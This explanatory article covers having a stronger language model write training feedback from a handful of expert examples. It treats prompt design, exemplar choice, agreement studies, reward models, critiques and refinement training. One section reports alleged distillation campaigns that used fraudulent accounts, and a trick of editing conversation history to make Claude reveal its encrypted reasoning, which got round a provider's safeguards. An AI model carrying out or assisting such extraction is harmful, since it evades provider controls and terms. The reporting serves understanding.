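# Using a stronger model to write training feedback from a few expert examples

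## What it means to have a stronger model write the feedback

Developers improve a language model by judging its outputs and training it on those judgements. In specialised fields, experts are the best judges, but their time is scarce and expensive. Developers therefore often show a capable language model a few outputs with an expert's feedback, then have that model write feedback in the same way on the rest.

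Suppose a hospital wants a small model that answers patients' questions about their medicines. A pharmacist reads 20 draft answers and comments on each, noting, for example, that one leaves out the warning about alcohol and another gives an adult dose to a parent who asked about a child. The developer shows a stronger model these 20 drafts and comments along with a new draft, and asks it to comment on the new draft in the same way. After repeating this for 20,000 new drafts, the developer trains the hospital's model on the resulting feedback.

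The pharmacist is the expert, the capable model is the annotator model, and the hospital's model is the student. The student often writes the drafts too, though the method works with drafts from any source. Twenty comments cannot cover every fault in 20,000 drafts. Where the comments give no guidance, the annotator follows habits from its own training, so the student learns a mixture of the pharmacist's judgement and the annotator's.

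### The stages, and the terms they need

The work usually runs through six stages.

1. The developer chooses the exemplars, the outputs with expert feedback that will serve as worked examples.
2. The developer writes a prompt (the text that the annotator receives) containing instructions, the exemplars and a slot for the output under review.
3. The annotator writes feedback on each output in turn.
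4. A filter removes feedback that looks wrong or useless. For computer code the filter can be a set of automatic tests.
5. The developer trains the student on what remains.
6. The expert checks a sample of the student's new outputs, since a rising score from the annotator proves little about what the expert would think.

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, or fragment of text, and it writes by choosing one token after another. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of examples in the prompt, and the model continues their pattern. This doesn't change the weights, so the effect doesn't carry over to other prompts. Zero-shot prompting gives instructions without examples. Either kind of prompt can include a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for what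 to look for and how much each criterion counts.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In its simplest form, the developer supplies inputs paired with good outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the student writes an answer and receives a reward, which is a number for how good the answer was. The algorithm then makes well-rewarded answers more likely, without needing a good output to copy.

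Reinforcement learning needs far more rewards than an expert could give, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes the basic sequence. Developers train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) if a model supplies the preferences.

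A reward model is a kind of proxy grader, a cheap grader that stands in for the expert during training. Every proxy differs from the expert somewhere, and heavy training against the proxy tends to expose those differences. Over-optimisation begins when the proxy's score keeps rising while the expert's score falls.

Before they trust an annotator, developers often look at its agreement rate, the share of items on which its judgement matches the human one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of annotator models, computed this rate by turning each of the annotator's probabilities into a choice and counting matches with the human votes. A 60 to 40 preference for one answer counted as a vote for that answer, so hesitant and confident matches weigh the same in this figure.

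Distillation means training one model on the outputs or judgements of another. People mostly use the word for a student that copies a stronger model's answers, but Lee and colleagues note that fitting a reward model to another model's preferences is also a form of distillation. The annotator's judgement shapes the hospital's student even if the student is never trained on an answer the annotator wrote.

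### Scores, preference labels, critiques and refinements

An annotator can return four kinds of feedback, and a small programming task shows how they differ. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer et al., 2023) gives the example of a program that should add the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The faulty version sorts the list and adds the first three entries. It gets the right answer, 37, on the example in the task description because that list contains only positive numbers, but it can fail on a list with a zero or a negative number. The critique and refinement below follow the paper's example; the score and the preference label are illustrations.

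| Kind of feedback | What the annotator returns | On the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A number on a fixed scale | 4 out of 10 |
| Preference label | A choice between two outputs, or a probability for each | 0.9 for a rival program that skips negatives, 0.1 for this one |
| Critique | A written account of what is right or wrong, and why | It adds the smallest numbers of any sign; it should ignore zero and negatives |
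| Refinement | A corrected version of the output | The same program with a line that drops every number not above zero |

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. It shows which program is better, but not whether the fault lies in the sorting, the adding or the negative numbers. A critique identifies the fault, but the standard algorithms cannot use a sentence of criticism as a reward, so it must first be converted into a number or a refinement. Refinements can be used directly for fine-tuning, but they take the most effort to write by hand. Chen and colleagues assume that saying what is wrong with a program is often easier than repairing it, which may take restructuring, reading documentation and testing.

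### Where the method came from

At first, people wrote the feedback used to train models. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) argued that each comparison between outputs reveals little about human preferences. They had a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 summarise 100 posts from the discussion site Reddit, and they wrote feedback on each summary themselves. The model then used the feedback to write 20 refinements of each summary. A separate program chose the refinement closest in meaning to the feedback, which the researchers reasoned often describes what the better text would look like. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen refinements.

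Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51 percent of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. The test covered only 100 posts, and the human summaries were the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts, so "roughly human-level" is a modest standard. Still, a hundred comments were enough to reach it when a model did the rewriting.

It also showed why the model in the middle had to be strong. In a preliminary test, the researchers told GPT-3 models of different sizes to remove specific offensive words from a sentence. The largest, with about 175 billion weights, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 percent of the time. A model with about 6.7 billion weights did so 8.7 percent of the time, and the smallest 1 percent. Small models of that period could barely follow a simple instruction about a text, let alone write one.

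People still wrote every comment in that work. Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI*, by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, had a model critique and revise its own answers using a list of written principles, and then had a model judge which of two answers fitted the principles better. Lee and colleagues credit this work as the first use of RLAIF, with a reward model trained on a mixture of human and model preferences. They also point out that it never tested one source of preferences against the other. *Constitutional AI* relied on general principles for guidance. A developer working with an expert can add the expert's examples, which convey standards that the expert may find hard to state as rules.

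### What human feedback costs

Chen and colleagues hired annotators to write a critique and a refinement for each of a set of faulty programs. Each sample cost $23 and took 27 minutes on average, though a tenth took 4 minutes or less and another tenth took 43 minutes or more. At those rates, 20,000 samples would cost $460,000 and take 9,000 hours, or between four and five years of full-time work for one person. The annotators were told to pick programs that looked easy to fix, and the tasks suited entry-level programmers, who charge less than a specialist reviewing medical advice would.

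Lee and colleagues estimated that preference labels on short texts cost less than a tenth as much from a model as from people. People produce these labels faster than they write a critique with a repair, so the estimate does not apply directly to the programming case. Lower cost also does not mean that model feedback works as well as human feedback. Lee and colleagues found that model preferences trained a summariser about as well as human ones, but Chen and colleagues got far worse results from model-written critiques than from human-written ones.

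Savings on this scale have made the practice routine. Synthetic data is training data that comes at least partly from another model. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, it has replaced or expanded much of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on bulk text. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the documented ancestry of 15 families of large models and records 2,778 dependencies on other models, datasets and similar material. Its 13 categories of dependency include data annotated by a model and training on another model's ratings. The true number of dependencies is probably higher, because the count relies on what developers disclose.

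### Whose model may be the annotator

The most capable annotators belong to companies that sell access to them but do not want customers to use them to build rivals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) alleges that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax violated the company's terms by conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of these, about one percent. Anthropic said DeepSeek's exchanges included rubric-based grading tasks that made Claude serve as a reward model for reinforcement learning. This is the annotator's role, and it suggests that a leading laboratory found Claude's judgements worth collecting as well as its answers.

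Anthropic based its attribution on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic called distillation itself legitimate and widely used; its complaint concerned competitors, false accounts and access from places where it does not sell Claude. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, described a sceptical reception, with commentators pointing to accusations about Anthropic's own data collection, such as a case over scraping Reddit. Lichtenberg also mentioned Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright suit by authors over books downloaded to train its models.

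Governments have since joined the dispute. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of systematically extracting capabilities from American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six answered requests for comment. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use.

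*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne, 2026) reports that distillation is not illegal, but that OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts the training of competing systems without its permission. A hospital's medicines model hardly competes with Claude or ChatGPT, whereas a general assistant trained on the same sort of feedback would. A good deal of ordinary commercial work falls between these two cases, and a developer doing such work should read the current terms before annotating anything, because the feedback is output of the provider's model.

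Providers also enforce these limits by technical means. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* reports that distillers made Claude print its encrypted reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation and sending the reasoning back with the edited version. Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 can no longer do this on several recent Claude models, and no account can on the newest ones. Such safeguards may be having an effect. The Chinese developer Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

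Some countermeasures could also harm honest customers. The US agencies recommended in September that providers subtly alter the output they send to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objected that any ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. Thousands of similar grading requests from one account look much like the traffic that Anthropic describes as a sign of distillation. A developer who is wrongly suspected could then train a student on feedback that the provider had deliberately made worse.

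## How the prompt and its examples carry the expert's judgement

The prompt is the annotator's only source of information about the expert's standards. Lee and colleagues build theirs from four parts: a preamble that describes the task, the exemplars, the item to annotate, and a short ending that cues the answer. They wrote a short version of the preamble, which essentially asked which response was better, and a detailed version, a kind of rubric that resembled the rating instructions human annotators usually receive.

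### A complete prompt for feedback on code

The example prompt below contains two programs that an expert has already reviewed, followed by a request to critique and score a faulty program from Chen and colleagues. That program is meant to add the three lowest positive numbers, but it fails to exclude negative ones.

```
Review short Python programs against their task descriptions.
For each program, write feedback that would help someone correct it,
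then give a score from 0 to 10.
```

Under the prompt's criteria, the stronger model checks the program against every condition in the task and reports only faults that change the result, ignoring naming and style. It gives an input on which the program fails, if there is one, and scores the program 5 or less if it fails on any valid input.

Task: Return the average of the even numbers in a list,
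or 0 if the list has none.
Program:
    def average_even(numbers):
        evens = [n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0]
        return sum(evens) / len(evens)
Feedback: The program divides by the count of even numbers without
checking that there are any. On [1, 3] it stops with an error; the
task asks for 0.
Score: 4

Task: Return the longest word in a sentence. If words tie, return
the first of them.
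Program:
    def f(s):
        x = s.split()
        return max(x, key=len)
Feedback: The program meets every condition. When words tie, max
returns the first, as the task asks.
Score: 10

Task: Return the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list.
Example: [10, 20, 30, 7] gives 37.
Program:
    def sum_three_lowest(numbers):
        return sum(sorted(numbers)[:3])
Feedback:
```

The opening lines are the instructions, and the four criteria are the rubric. The two reviewed programs are the exemplars, and the program under review follows in the same layout. The prompt ends with the closing cue "Feedback:", so the model will most likely continue with another comment and then a score. A good comment would point out that sorting the whole list lets zero and negative numbers into the sum. It would include an input such as [-5, 1, 2, 3], for which the program returns -2 instead of 6. The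 score after it would be about 4.

The averaging exemplar shows the format (a comment and then a score), the length (a couple of sentences) and how strict the expert is. Its program works on almost every list but gets only 4 out of 5, where an annotator without the exemplar might have given 5. The longest-word exemplar shows that poor names and missing comments don't lower the score, since its program has both and still gets full marks. It also shows that "nothing is wrong" is an acceptable answer.

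The model writes the comment before the score so that the score can depend on the fault the comment identifies. If the score came first, the comment could only justify a number the model had already written.

A preference label needs a different cue. Lee and colleagues end the prompt with "Preferred Response=" and read off the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token. They rescale the two so that they add up to one:

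p(1) = P("1") / (P("1") + P("2"))

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.45 and "2" a probability of 0.30, with the rest spread over other tokens, the label is 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. To get reasoning before the label, they replace the cue with a request to explain which response is better. They then add the model's explanation to the original prompt, followed by the usual cue. They run each pair in both orders and average the results, because the order of the responses can affect the label.

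### What the exemplars leave open

A model can easily copy the format and scale of an example, but the rule behind a judgement is much harder to recover because many rules fit the same few verdicts. The expert may have given the averaging program a 4 because it crashed, because it ignored a condition in the task, or because every wrong result loses six points. All three rules also fit the 10 for the longest-word program, but they lead to different scores for the program under review, which never crashes but returns a wrong sum without warning. An expert who worries mostly about crashes might give it a 5. Another might give it a 2, reasoning that nobody notices a silent error until it has done damage.

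An example rules out only the rules that would have given it a different verdict. Ten more programs that crash would not show whether the expert scores a crash differently from a wrong number. A matched pair is more informative because it shows the expert's scores for two versions of the same program, one that stops with an error and one that returns a wrong number. If the expert can put the rule into words, adding it to the rubric is simpler still.

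Professional judgement includes many rules like this. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with human judges on 29 rating tasks. On a medical-safety task, a nurse often chose the label "not medical" where the models, given no examples, chose "non-serious". The models matched the nurse's labels only 6 to 11 percent of the time. Both labels can describe a harmless question about health. The nurse seems to have applied a rule about what counts as medical at all, which the models couldn't have learned from the label names alone.

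### Choosing and arranging the exemplars

The same model with the same instructions can annotate quite differently when given different examples. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) asked models to copy out the parts of a Wikipedia article that were relevant to a query, and compared the results with passages that human assessors had highlighted. Every prompt contained six examples, but some prompts used very short articles, some used medium-length ones and others used longer ones.

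With very short articles as exemplars, GPT-4.1-mini reached a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.71 on one collection. Precision here is the share of the copied text that people had also highlighted, and recall is the share of the highlighted text that the model found. With longer exemplars, precision fell to 0.57 and recall rose to 0.80. The model counted more text as relevant, although the instructions hadn't changed. The exemplars also affected how often the model replied that an article contained no relevant information. Human assessors had judged all 4,858 articles relevant, but the model gave this reply in 19 cases with the very short exemplars, 173 with the longer ones and 340 with those of medium length.

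Saha and colleagues then deliberately chose new exemplars for the items on which two models had failed with every exemplar set. GPT-4o-mini's average precision on these items was 0.34 when the relevant passage made up a small part of each exemplar article and 0.16 when it made up a large part. On a second collection, the figures were 0.29 and 0.13. The hard items mostly had a small relevant passage in a long text, so exemplars that posed the same difficulty helped most. The researchers did not run the highlighting task without exemplars, so these figures show that the choice of exemplars matters but not that any set beats plain instructions.

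Examples can also be chosen for their similarity to the item being judged. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on hate speech, offensive language and abusive language. They used examples that resembled the item, examples on which human annotators had disagreed most, or examples that met both conditions. The choice of examples notably affected the results, but ordering them randomly or from clear cases to disputed ones made little difference. Saha and colleagues cite older work on sentiment classification in which order could be crucial, so it is worth trying a second order before annotating 20,000 items.

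Muscato and colleagues also found that prompts with examples often failed to reproduce the range of human opinion on an item. A handful of examples is therefore not a reliable way to make the annotator's probabilities reflect real disagreement among experts.

The balance of verdicts also matters, because the annotator continues whatever pattern it sees, including a pattern of finding a fault in all five exemplars. Small models in particular can continue a pattern after it stops making sense. In the highlighting study, the item under review was the seventh in the prompt, and with one exemplar set Llama 3.1 8B invented an eighth in about 14 to 16 percent of its replies, while GPT-4.1-mini never did. Including a program with no faults in the code prompt guards against automatic fault-finding, but balance alone doesn't make exemplars useful. Van den Burg and colleagues used a balanced set, with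 one exemplar for every possible label, and the average gain was still very small.

Annotators can also copy the content of an exemplar. In the code prompt, the comment in the averaging exemplar is about a missing check. An annotator that imitates it too closely might object that the new program doesn't check for lists with fewer than three positive numbers. This would sound like the expert, but the task has no requirement about short lists, and the comment misses the negative numbers. Varying the kinds of fault and the phrasing across exemplars makes such copying less likely. Searching for long phrases shared by an exemplar and many of the new comments will reveal the most obvious copying.

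### Verdicts without reasons

Experts who are short of time may supply scores without comments. Some evidence suggests that such examples do harm, though it comes from diagnosis rather than annotation. In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a real case report and asked about what came next, such as which test the doctors ordered. They compared a prompt without examples to one with five, each showing the right answer but no reasoning.

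Accuracy fell for most models. Qwen3.5-397B dropped from 53.2 to 47.0 percent and Qwen3.6-27B from 55.2 to 51.1. The two versions of GPT-5.6 lost less than a point each, well within the margin of error. Among the models the researchers had not trained for the task, only HuatuoGPT-3-8B improved, from 37.8 to 39.8 percent. It was the weakest of them at following general instructions, and seeing the answer format probably helped.

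Ben Shoham and colleagues think the exemplars' bare answers led the models to write short, poorly reasoned replies. They report that the loss was largest where a model reasoned most without exemplars. This is plausible, but they didn't run the obvious comparison of adding reasoning to the same exemplars.

Lee and colleagues included written reasoning in some of their exemplars, but it didn't improve the results. With the detailed preamble, adding two exemplars lowered agreement on summaries by 1.1 points without reasoning and by 1.2 points with it. They used an older model and an easier task. An expert's reasons are still worth collecting when the annotator has to write critiques, because a score alone gives it no critique to imitate.

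### Whether exemplars raise agreement

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 Large. They measured how often the model agreed with human preferences when choosing the better summary, the more helpful reply or the less harmful reply, with 3,000 to 4,000 items for each task.

| Prompt | Exemplars | Summaries (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
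| Short preamble | 0 | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short preamble | 1 | 76.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| Short preamble | 2 | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Detailed preamble | 0 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed preamble | 1 | 76.2 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Detailed preamble | 2 | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Detailed preamble | 8 | 69.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Detailed preamble, reasoning first | 0 | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed preamble, reasoning first | 1 | 77.4 | 67.4 | 69.9 |
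| Detailed preamble, reasoning first | 2 | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |

With this many items, each figure varies by about 0.7 or 0.8 of a point by chance, so the drop from 76.1 to 75.7 on summaries is small enough to be chance. The drop to 69.8 with eight exemplars is far too large for that. The rise from 69.4 to 72.1 on harmlessness is probably also too large to be chance, although it disappeared when the model reasoned first.

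The researchers had picked their exemplars by hand for quality and variety. To check whether poor exemplars explained the result, they repeated the one-exemplar test on summaries ten times, with a different random exemplar each time. The best of the ten agreed with people 76.1 percent of the time, the same as with no exemplar. The choice of annotator model mattered much more than the prompt. On summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people 62.7 percent of the time, 15 points below the largest.

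Later studies with other models and other kinds of judgement also found small or uneven gains. Van den Burg and colleagues added one example per label, always a case on which the human judges had agreed. Average agreement rose by 0.8 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 for Llama 3 70B. The changes varied widely between tasks. When Claude rated the fluency of summaries, agreement rose from 4.5 to 35.6 percent, but its average change over the other 28 tasks was slightly negative.

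*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) is the closest match to the pharmacist's situation. In cases where the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, two automatic techniques and one lawyer each picked out passages meant to explain that outcome. A second legal expert judged whether each set of passages supported the finding and whether it was sufficient to reach it. Three language models then made the same judgements, with or without four of the expert's assessments and comments as examples.

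The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On sufficiency, adding the exemplars raised Gemma 2's kappa from -0.03 to 0.20, lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.40 to 0.30 and barely changed Mixtral's, from 0.22 to 0.20. On support, Gemma and Mixtral improved and Llama got worse. Namazov and colleagues also tried a polished version of the expert's brief comments, which gave lower agreement in five of six comparisons. These results are very uncertain because the test covered only 30 sets of passages. The 95 percent interval for Gemma's 0.20, for example, runs from -0.15 to 0.53. The test gives no reason to think that an expert's comments work better as exemplars than ordinary labels do, but it is too small to rule that out.

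The broadest evidence comes from *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. A model passed on a dataset if its labels could replace one human annotator's without a marked loss of agreement. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when given five examples, and in 75 when given none.

The effect of exemplars varied between models, which the totals don't show. With exemplars, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 13 to 16 passes out of 20, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 7 to 5 out of 17. A majority vote over three prompts (one plain, one with exemplars and one that asked for reasoning) produced 83 passes, more than any of the three alone.

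The results also vary by the kind of judgement. Omar and colleagues replace one person's label on a three-person panel with the model's, then measure the panel's agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding examples to the prompt lowered agreement for all five commercial models on SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, and for eight of the eleven models on MultiPref, which records preferences between answers. These two datasets are the most similar to the feedback developers use in training.

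On the Loneliness dataset, by contrast, examples raised the figure for all eleven models, often by a lot. GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 0.32 to 0.59. But the human annotators had agreed with one another almost perfectly, at 0.90, so the models still fell well short and none passed.

The same study tested zero to fifteen randomly chosen exemplars on five of the datasets. In most cases, results changed little beyond three to five exemplars, and only four pass-or-fail results changed after the fifth. However, results on EPIC, a dataset about irony, were more sensitive to the number of exemplars, and two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen exemplars on SOMOS, a dataset of ratings for synthetic speech. Five is therefore a reasonable starting point, as long as the developer has first checked that exemplars help at all.

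All these figures concern labels and ratings, so they don't measure how examples affect a written critique, such as whether it names a failing input or stops after two sentences. A developer who needs critiques in a consistent form may want examples even if they don't raise the agreement rate.

### Why the gains are small

Lee and colleagues suggest that their annotator may already have understood summaries and helpfulness well enough that the examples were unhelpful or distracting. The model also had little room to improve, because it agreed with human annotators about as often as they agree with one another, which is only 73 to 77 percent of the time on the same summary data. The model's test was somewhat easier, though, because it kept only the summaries on which a human judge had been confident.

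Omar and colleagues' results fit the idea that exemplars add little to a task the model can already do. On CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, every model scored between 0.73 and 0.80 with or without exemplars. On a hate-speech dataset, exemplars raised the panel figure by 0.08 to 0.16 for all six smaller open models but hardly changed it for the five commercial ones. The weaker models apparently still had something to learn from the examples.

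Familiarity with the task can't explain why agreement sometimes falls, though. Eight examples shouldn't lower agreement for a model that can already judge summaries, but PaLM 2 lost more than seven points. The prompts fitted within the model's input limit, so nothing was cut off. Van den Burg and colleagues suspect that long prompts make the instructions harder to follow. That is a better explanation than familiarity, but a drop as large as PaLM 2's may be a weakness of older models. Agreement mostly held steady for newer models with up to fifteen examples, and their losses on summaries and preferences were much smaller.

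For specialist work, the most likely obstacle is that the examples don't show the expert's criteria. This seems to have happened with loneliness, where the human annotators clearly shared a convention and five exemplars conveyed part of it. It also happened with the nurse's labels, but a remedy outside the prompt worked much better there. Van den Burg and colleagues used the model and human labels for up to 100 items to fit a simple mapping, in effect a lookup table that replaces each model label with the human label that most often accompanied it. Agreement with the nurse rose from 6–11 percent to 68–80 percent, and one or two examples per category were enough for most of the gain.

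Some of the gains from mapping are less impressive than they look. Three models that had agreed with people on the fluency of summaries less than 5 percent of the time all reached about 80 percent after mapping. Such similar results suggest that the table was turning nearly everything into the most common human label. A table that did this would score well but be useless for telling a fluent summary from a clumsy one.

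Still, the nurse's case shows that a few labels can contain enough information to correct a mismatch. The mapping had an advantage over the exemplars because it used the model's answers as well as the nurse's. An ordinary exemplar includes only the expert's answer, so the annotator gets no indication that its own answer would have been different.

A developer can use that comparison to build the prompt. The developer should first set aside ten of the pharmacist's 20 comments, chosen at random, for testing. The annotator then reviews the other ten drafts with only the instructions, and the developer looks for disagreements with the pharmacist. The drafts where they disagree make the best exemplars, and the pharmacist can explain what the annotator missed, which often gives a new line for the rubric. If the developer chose exemplars before setting aside the test set, the difficult drafts would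 be used up and the annotator would be tested on the ones it already got right.

Ten drafts are enough to reveal a gross mismatch like the nurse's, but too few to detect a difference of two points. In most of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, exemplars raised or lowered results by no more than about that much.

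## How the feedback becomes training data

Once the prompt works well enough, the annotator can comment on all 20,000 drafts. Developers can turn those comments into training data in several ways, and the method they choose determines how much of the expert's judgement the data retains.

### Preference labels

Lee and colleagues train their reward model on soft labels, such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. The reward model gives each response a score, s1 or s2. A softmax function converts the two scores into the reward model's own probability that the first response is better:

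q(1) = exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2))

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which is smallest when q matches the label p:

loss = −[p(1) log q(1) + p(2) log q(2)]

Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.2. Then q(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.71. Because q(1) is higher than the annotator's label of 0.6, training draws the scores together until they differ by 0.41, where q(1) is 0.6 and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.67. Rounding the label to 1 and 0 would discard the annotator's uncertainty, and training would push the same two scores further apart because the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

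The label is an average over both orders of the responses, so it doesn't show why the annotator hesitated. An annotator that gives a response 0.6 in both orders produces the same label as one that gives it 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, though the second annotator is mostly reacting to position. A developer who stores both scores can drop the pairs where the two differ widely.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, a draft that gives the right dose but omits the alcohol warning gets one low score, which counts against the whole draft, including the correct dose. The student has to learn by trial and error, over many answers, that the warning was missing, though the pharmacist could have explained this in one sentence.

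The reward model also becomes outdated during training, because it learned from the student's early answers and the later ones look less and less like them. Lee and colleagues therefore tried training without it and had the annotator rate each new answer from 1 to 10 instead. They multiply each possible rating by the probability the annotator gives it and add up the results. For example, if the annotator gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. They then rescale the score to lie between −1 and 1.

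People preferred the summaries from direct scoring to those from the reward model 60 percent of the time when both set-ups used the same small annotator. But direct scoring requires running the annotator on every answer the student writes in training, which gets expensive if the annotator is a large commercial model.

### Critiques as text to imitate

A model can be fine-tuned to write critiques. The input is a question with an answer to review, and the target is the annotator's critique. In an early example, *Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2024) collected GPT-4's critiques of other models' explanations and fine-tuned much smaller Llama 2 models to write similar ones.

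Training a critic to imitate the feedback produces a model that a developer can run without paying for the annotator each time. This method keeps the full text of the feedback, but it doesn't improve the student until some other method uses the new critiques. Imitation also gives the critic no way to distinguish real faults from invented ones, since it learns to reproduce both.

Some researchers have trained the student on critiques, hoping that a model that learns to find mistakes will make fewer. In *Critique-Guided Distillation*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 50,000 critiques from GPT-4o. The Llama model's average on five mathematics tests rose from 41.3 to 43.5 percent, but its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 76.9 to 55.6. They suggest that the model had learned to produce critiques where users wanted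 answers.

Critiques work better as a side task. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model criticise the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama practised predicting these critiques while also learning from rewards for its answers. It scored 88.0 percent on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, compared with 37.3 percent when trained with rewards alone. The gain was much smaller on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, where the score rose from 52.6 to 56.7 percent.

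Song and colleagues explain that the student learns little from rewards when it rarely succeeds. Before training, it solved only 5.8 percent of the puzzles, so most attempts earned no reward and looked equally bad. A critique gives the student something specific to learn from each failure.

### Critiques as a means to better answers

Imitation learning from language feedback uses the critique to produce a corrected answer and then trains the student on the correction. For code, Chen and colleagues give this algorithm:

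1. Sample programs from the student and keep those that fail their tests.
2. Obtain a critique of each failed program.
3. Give a refinement model the task, the failed program and the critique, and have it write corrected versions.
4. Run the tests and discard every refinement that fails.
5. Fine-tune the student with the task as input and a surviving refinement as target.

People wrote the critiques in the main version of the experiment, but an annotator model can do step 2 instead. In step 5, the student receives only a correct program, usually one close to its own attempt. It does not see the failed program or the critique.

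The method has a formal objective. It defines an ideal distribution over all possible answers y to a task x, in which the weight of an answer grows with its reward R:

p*(y | x) ∝ exp(β R(x, y))

The constant β sets how strongly the distribution favours good answers. If a passing program has a reward of 1 and a failing program 0, then with β = 3 each passing program gets about 20 times the weight of each failing one. The training objective is to minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the ideal distribution p* and the student's own. Minimising it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on answers drawn from p*.

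Nobody can draw from p* directly, because that would mean scoring every possible program. Steps 1 to 4 are a substitute that produces mostly good answers. Strictly, each answer y should count in proportion to p*(y)/q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the four steps produce it.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), the follow-up to their 2022 summarisation study, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues point out that q can't be computed, so they treat it as constant. They also let β grow without limit, which leaves only the best refinement of each draft and reduces the method to plain fine-tuning on those refinements. The derivation explains what the method aims for, but with these simplifications it doesn't guarantee that the student achieves it.

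The test in step 4 checks only the program, so a mistaken critique can appear to have worked when a capable refinement model ignores it and repairs the program anyway. Chen and colleagues saw this with a model annotator, whose refinements were often correct even when its feedback wasn't. They also shuffled a set of human critiques so that each program came with a critique of a different program. Within ten attempts, their model repaired 13.8 percent of the programs with the right critiques and 4.0 percent with the shuffled ones.

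A bad critique that leads to a good program doesn't harm the student. But the developer may wrongly take the pass rate as proof that the critiques are sound and use them to train a critic. The test also removes the hardest tasks. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 39 percent of the tasks produced no passing refinement and so contributed nothing to the student's training.

Summaries and medical advice can't be checked with unit tests. Scheurer and colleagues had a model write five refinements of each summary, then asked a model whether each one was an improvement that incorporated the feedback. They kept the refinement with the highest average probability of "yes" over five wordings of the question. Evaluators preferred this choice to a random refinement 56.0 percent of the time. They preferred the choice made by the 2022 study's similarity measure only 48.3 percent of the time, no better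 than chance, and the longest refinement 65.0 percent of the time. Unlike a unit test, this kind of filter rewards a refinement for following the feedback, so it can approve one that faithfully follows feedback that is wrong.

Much of the improvement came without any critique. When the model revised its summaries without feedback, evaluators preferred the new version to the original 59.4 percent of the time. A human critique raised this to 63.9 percent, and selecting the best of five raised it to 69.1 percent. The critique also changed what the model fixed. Revisions addressed the most important point of the feedback 49.6 percent of the time when the model had seen it and 30.8 percent when it hadn't. Developers should run the same comparison before paying for critiques, because some of the apparent benefit may come from giving the model a second try.

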